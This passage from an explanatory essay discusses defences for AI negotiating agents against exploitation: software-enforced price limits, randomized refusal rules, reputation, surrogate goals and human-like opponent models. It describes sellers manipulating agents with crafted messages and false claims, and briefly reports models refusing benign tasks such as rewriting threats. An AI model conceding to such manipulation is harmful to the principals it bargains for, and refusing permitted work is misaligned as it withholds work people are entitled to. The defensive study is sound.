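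Refusing good offers on purpose works only against an agent that infers a value from each refusal and bases its next offer on that value. GPT-4o made similar inferences about candies in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, but the Qwen agents in the car negotiations had accurate information about their counterparts and still used it badly. Expecting rationality therefore probably explains only a small part of what language models have conceded so far. It can't explain the losses below the outside option or the discounts in the shop, and it is at best one of several possible causes when an agent accepts a small but positive share. It could matter more as models improve. An agent that ignored false rules and refused to give discounts, but took every refusal as honest evidence of what the seller could get elsewhere, would still overpay a seller who turned down good offers on purpose.

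## How to make agents harder to exploit

The company that runs an agent often can't tell why it overpaid. The simplest defence works without knowing.

### A limit the agent can't change

The manufacturer can buy the part elsewhere for 600. It can tell the agent this and also have separate software check every deal before it becomes binding, rejecting any price above 600. The software would then block a higher price even if the seller persuaded the agent to accept it.

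In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a software check that rejected anything below the break-even share of 30 points would have prevented GPT-OSS-120B from losing points and limited the attacker's gain to at most 40 points instead of 65.

A limit of 600 still lets the seller have his 580. To protect some of its surplus, the manufacturer has to commit to a tighter limit, which can lose it deals. Suppose the sellers' outside options are spread evenly between 500 and 600, and every seller who can profit at the limit charges exactly that price. With a limit of 580, the manufacturer deals with four sellers in five and gains 20 each time, an average of 16 per seller. With a limit of 550, it deals with half of the sellers and gains 50 each time, an average of 25. At 520, the average falls back to 16. The best limit is 550, which turns away half of the sellers with whom a deal was possible.

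The other side can set limits too. The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing that the other has done the same. Similarly, a purchasing agent that can pay at most 550 can't reach a deal with a seller who has committed to accepting no less than 580.

The check also has to cover the whole deal, or concessions may shift elsewhere, as they did from discounts to refunds in Anthropic's shop. A seller who can't get a higher price may ask for payment in advance or a weaker warranty instead. The figure of 600 should come from the manufacturer's records. If the agent can change it, a seller can raise the limit by convincing the agent that the other supplier has run out of stock.

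### Refusing at random

Within the limit, the agent needs a way to respond to "80 of the 100 or no deal" that doesn't encourage sellers to make that demand. Always accepting rewards the demand, but an agent that always refuses loses the 20 it could have had whenever the seller isn't bluffing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety and decision theory, suggests in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) that an agent should accept an unfair deal only if the other side also ends up worse off than under a fair one. His example is a prisoner's dilemma repeated four times, in which full cooperation gives each player 12 points and a failure to agree gives each 8. If a counterpart proposes 14 for itself and 9 for the agent, the agent would get one point more by agreeing than by refusing, but anyone who could predict that it would agree would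 offer it the same 9. It can safely agree to 11 for the counterpart and 10 for itself, because the counterpart would have done better with the fair 12.

A buyer can apply this by ordering less. Suppose the manufacturer needs ten parts. At 550 each, the seller gains 500 on the order. If he insists on 580, the agent can buy six from him and the other four elsewhere at 600 each. The seller gains 480, and the manufacturer gains 120 instead of nothing. Yudkowsky warns that this fails if the other side can get the same offer again elsewhere. A seller who could sell his last four parts to another of the manufacturer's agents at 580 would lose nothing by overcharging.

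When there is only one part to buy, the agent can reduce the chance of a deal instead of the quantity. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, describes a rule for this. If the fair share is 50 and the seller demands *d*, the agent accepts with probability

*p* = (50 / *d*)^1.01.

Without the exponent, a seller who demanded 80 would succeed 62.5% of the time and earn 50 on average, the same as from a fair demand. The exponent reduces the probability slightly, so he earns a little less on average the more he demands. The table applies the rule to several demands. The last column shows how often people accept the same split in an ultimatum game, according to figures Yudkowsky cites for a $10 game.

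| Seller's demand | Agent accepts | Seller's average | Agent's average | People accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 96% |
| 60 | 83% | 49.9 | 33.3 | 79% |
| 70 | 71% | 49.8 | 21.4 | 45% |
| 80 | 62% | 49.8 | 12.4 | 27% |
| 90 | 55% | 49.7 | 5.5 | 20% |

The rule depends only on what the seller asks for, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether he is bluffing, committed or faking anger. Ordinary software can make the random draw, so the seller can't talk the agent out of a refusal.

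The obvious objection is that the rule wastes deals that would have benefited both sides, 38% of them when a seller demands 80. Yudkowsky accepts this waste. He devised the rule after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give the other side no reason to misstate its preferences. The rule is meant to waste as little as possible while keeping the incentives right.

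The rule is also a weak deterrent. A seller who demands 80 instead of 50 loses 0.2 points on average, which pride or a little optimism could easily outweigh, while the agent loses 37.6. People refuse low offers much more often than the rule requires, and someone who demands 80 from them averages only about 22. Yudkowsky thinks this harshness may make sense when some responders are soft. Suppose most agents accept a demand for 70 70% of the time, which gives the seller 49 on average, but a few accept it 90% of the time, which gives him 63. If more than one agent in 14 is soft, demanding 70 from everyone earns the seller more than asking for 50. A company whose competitors use compliant agents would therefore need its own agent to refuse high demands more often, and more deals would fail.

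A refusal also has to be final. If the seller can come back and settle for 50 after the agent turns down his 80, he averages nearly 69 per demand, with 50 of that coming from demands that succeed and almost 19 from those that fail. Readers raised this problem in comments on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), an online essay that defends the rule. One suggested fix is to reject every early offer, keep making counteroffers, and draw at random only when the seller reaches his best price. But a seller may also return with a lower price because his other customer has dropped out. The agent can't always tell this from a tactic, so it loses honest business if it refuses to reopen talks.

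Another commenter questioned whether the rule would deter threats. The agent tries to influence the seller by fixing its policy in advance, but the seller has the same reason to fix his demand and ignore the agent's policy. The logic of the situation doesn't determine which of them should adapt.

The rule gives no protection against a seller who lies about his outside option. Suppose he falsely claims that another customer will pay 570. The surplus then appears to lie between 570 and 600, so an even split would set the price at 585. An agent that believes him will accept 580 every time, because it is below the even split. Randomised refusal can discourage excessive demands, but the agent still has to know what the seller would get elsewhere.

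### A reputation for firmness

Random refusals deter only sellers who know about them. The agent deals with thousands of sellers, so it has a reason to build a reputation even if each seller meets it only once. In 1989 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine extended the chain store argument to long-lived players like this. They showed that a patient player who meets a series of short-lived opponents can earn nearly as much as if it could publicly commit to a strategy, provided the opponents think there is some chance that it is already committed to that strategy.

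Suppose sellers think there is a 1% chance that the agent is an obstinate type that refuses anything below 50, and they can see how it treated earlier sellers. A profit-maximising seller demands 80 only if he thinks the chance of refusal is below 3/8, because otherwise asking for 50 earns more. If the agent refuses, sellers using Bayes' rule divide the probability that it is obstinate by the chance of refusal he expected, which multiplies that probability by at least 8/3.

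After four such refusals, the agent's reputation has risen from 1% to more than 50%. Sellers then expect to lose by demanding 80, so they ask for 50. The agent gives up at most four deals worth 20 each and then earns 30 more from every seller, so it recovers its loss by the third of these sellers.

Giving in to a threat encourages other extorters. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats, identifies this as the strongest effect of giving in on the victim's reputation. If an agent with a public record pays a seller 580, the manufacturer's next purchase will cost more too.

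The calculation depends on sellers seeing the agent's record. In the Osaka experiment, participants knew nothing about how GPT-5.4 had treated anyone else, so the model had no reputation to protect. A company could publish how often its agent accepts each kind of demand. It would also have to keep the agent consistent, since a single concession in the record would show that the agent isn't an obstinate type.

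Dealing with so many people also makes the agent a better target. Every copy of it has the same weaknesses, so a message that works on one will probably work on the others. Suppose a seller tries 60 messages, about as many as Wang and colleagues tried for each target, and each attempt loses him an ordinary deal worth 50, for a total cost of 3,000. If he finds a message that gets him 80 every time, he gains 30 per deal and needs a hundred deals to recover that cost. Few sellers would bother, but a thousand sellers could split the cost and all use the message, much as shoppers compared the discounts they got from a haggling bot.

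The company therefore needs to notice a successful trick before it spreads. It can compare prices across all its negotiations, look for groups of unusually bad deals, and use them to write new rules for the agent's prompt. Wang and colleagues wrote rules this way from their targets' losses. Seeing every negotiation gives the company an advantage over a single human buyer, who sees only his own mistakes.

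### Giving threats a harmless target

If all the seller can do is walk away, the manufacturer loses only its 20 when a threat fails. Other threats can do much more damage. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) imagine Alice threatening to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob's AI agent refuses, she may run the advertisements, wasting her money and hurting him.

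A surrogate goal is an extra goal that Bob gives his agent to draw threats away from what he values. For example, he might tell the agent to care about Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as he would about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld thought of the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

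The surrogate goal protects Bob from the harm of failed threats, but Alice can still profit from successful ones, so the agent is no less exploitable by the measure used here. The idea is attractive because Alice loses nothing by it and has no reason to resist it, as she might if Bob's agent refused all threats. But if the agent reacts the same way to threats against either goal, she also has no reason to switch to the harmless threat against the surrogate. The research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk therefore proposes making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate than about the original goal.

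Surrogate goals could also attract new threats. Someone who wouldn't dare to spread false rumours about a business, because he might end up in court, could threaten to burn his own banknotes with much less risk. To avoid inviting such threats, the agent has to consider the risk to the threatener when it decides which threats are equivalent.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal at all. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and then corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent firm threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in an online directory. In the surrogate version, the firm threatens to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would have cost. The researchers compared four methods:

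- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat the two kinds of threat alike.
- A three-step method split the work between separate calls to the model. One decided whether the text contained a threat to burn money, another rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and the last answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.
- A variation on the three-step method used a model fine-tuned, or trained further on examples, to do the rewriting.
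- In the last method, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to answer threats to burn money as a model would answer ordinary ones.

The researchers ran each scenario 20 times and measured how closely the rate at which a model gave in to the surrogate threat matched its original rate for the ordinary threat. A model that gave in often could therefore score as well as one that seldom did. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method was nearly as good, and the single prompt did much worse with every model. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so its three-step test had only 55 usable scenarios.

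The researchers also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A surrogate goal shouldn't change an agent's choices in these cases. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The single prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned in writing and by more than 10 when it didn't, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The single prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step method.

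Their preliminary tests reveal more about exploitation. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. To get usable results, the researchers had to tell the models to ignore empty, impossible and harmless threats and to give in to severe and credible ones, with examples of each. The main results therefore don't show how well a model would tell empty threats from credible ones without help.

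Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few truly pointless threats in their training data. In ordinary writing, someone who makes an odd threat usually has some reason to think it will work. A model that relies on this pattern concedes because it assumes the threatener is sensible, which is close to the strict form of the claim. This explanation is a guess, but the weakness matters in purchasing, where a seller's threat to scrap his own part is equally pointless. Telling an agent to first ask how much a threatened act would harm its principal is a simple precaution, whether or not the agent has a surrogate goal.

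The models in these tests were several generations old when the paper appeared in April 2026. Nobody played the threatener, so the tests can't show whether a person would switch to the harmless threat. The researchers propose measuring how much other agents could extract with each kind of threat, which would test exploitation more directly.

### Expecting people to act like people

A better model of people would correct an agent's expectation that its counterparts are rational, which is the claimed cause of the whole problem. Some of the best evidence that this can work comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players both cooperate and compete, and all move at the same time. In the "no-press" version, they can't exchange messages.

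A program that learns only by playing against copies of itself may expect moves that people never make, while one that only imitates people also copies their mistakes. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) combined the two approaches. The method starts with a network trained to imitate human moves, then searches for better ones, with a penalty, scaled by a number λ, for departing from what a person would do.

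Human-like play and good play conflict less than one might expect. With λ at 0.1, the program predicted people's moves in 226 games as accurately as pure imitation did, and it scored much higher over 700 games. With λ lowered to 0.001, it played even better, and still played more like a human than a search with no penalty did.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of penalty in training. Their program learned a model of human play and a good response to it at the same time. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts, two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. The tournament measured success against ordinary play, though, and players couldn't send messages, so nobody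 could bluff Diplodocus with words.

A bargaining agent most needs a realistic model of people when it makes the last offer. Suppose the agent offers a seller some multiple of 10 out of 100 and isn't sure whether he will accept any offer or respond like the people in the table above. If he will accept any offer, offering 10 leaves the agent with 90. If he responds like the people in the table, he accepts 10 only 20% of the time and 40 about 79% of the time. Offering 40 becomes the better choice once the agent thinks he is slightly more likely than not to respond like them. To bargain sensibly with people, an agent can still allow for the possibility that they are rational and will accept any offer, but it has to give substantial weight to the possibility that they will reject low ones.

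*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) develops a formal version of this idea for games, such as bargaining, in which both sides can gain or lose together. It assumes that an opponent probably plays a best response but may, with a small probability, do whatever is worst for the player. If the player has data on the opponent, it can use a prediction from that data in place of the worst case.

People can manipulate any model that learns from their behaviour. A seller can turn down good offers for a week so that the agent learns to expect refusals, as in the example with the Bayesian agent and the blue chips. Research on safe exploitation is meant to limit the damage. Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) describes the aim as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game, which is what a perfect player can secure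 on average against any opponent. According to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) studied strategies for repeated games that use a model of the opponent and the history of the match to balance exploitation against an explicit allowance for risk.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* adds a test before the player uses a new strategy. The method calculates the most any opponent could win against that strategy and uses this figure to control the risk. A company could similarly have another model attack each new version of its agent before release, although these attacks can miss weaknesses that an exact calculation would find.

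The main obstacle is that safe exploitation has worked mostly in small zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss and researchers can calculate perfect play in advance. Jeary and Turrini relax the need for perfect play by measuring safety against the worst result that the player's own imperfect strategy could suffer. But bargaining isn't zero-sum, and because a seller can always walk away, the most an agent can guarantee itself is its outside option. For a purchasing agent, safety in this sense therefore requires only a limit of 600, which simple software can enforce.

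Better information about people won't help an agent that doesn't act on it, like the Qwen agents that bargained over a car. Adding typical human acceptance rates to the prompt would be easy to try, but the company would have to check that this changes the agent's offers and not only its explanations.

### What firmness costs honest people

Some sellers who demand 80 really can't accept less, so threatening to refuse won't lower their price. The best policy depends largely on how common these sellers are. Suppose a fixed share of sellers demands 80 whatever the agent does. The rest know the agent's policy and ask for the price, up to 80, that earns them the most. The table shows the agent's average surplus under three policies.

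| Share who always demand 80 | Accept every demand | Refuse anything below 50 | Refuse at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 45 | 46 |
| 50% | 20 | 25 | 31 |
| 90% | 20 | 5 | 16 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 12 |

Always refusing beats giving in as long as fewer than 60% of sellers are immovable, and refusing at random beats it up to about 80%. The last row also describes an agent whose policy nobody knows, because if every seller demands 80 expecting to get it, the agent loses money by refusing and deters no one. A company that makes its agent firmer without telling its suppliers may end up only with fewer deals.

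The table counts only the manufacturer's side. Each refusal costs the manufacturer 20 and the seller 80, and many of those sellers will have done nothing dishonest. A salesman may have no authority over the price. Another may think 60 is his fair share because he did extra work to finish the part early. Randomised refusal is fairly mild for the second man, since he still gets a deal five times in six, but if he is refused, he has no way of knowing why.

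Confused people are harder to deal with. A seller might ask for 580 because he thinks the price has to include delivery. An agent that considers only the demand would treat him as greedy, although one question could clear up the mistake. But people could exploit an agent that stops to ask by feigning confusion, much as GPT-3.5's impossible trades led GPT-4 to make concessions.

Making agents harder to exploit may hurt people in need the most. When an agent sells an item that cost 40, a buyer who says he has only 45 may be telling the truth. If he is and the agent insists on 50, its principal misses a profit of 5 and the buyer goes without. But if the agent lowers the price for everyone who claims to be poor, people who can afford 50 will make the same claim. Better reading of emotion doesn't solve this, because a practised pretender may sound more desperate than someone who is embarrassed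 to ask for help.

Asking for proof, such as another customer's written offer or confirmation from head office, works better with large suppliers than with a sole trader who made his other deal over the phone. The agent can't easily tell him from a bluffer, and he may also be the seller who most needs the sale.
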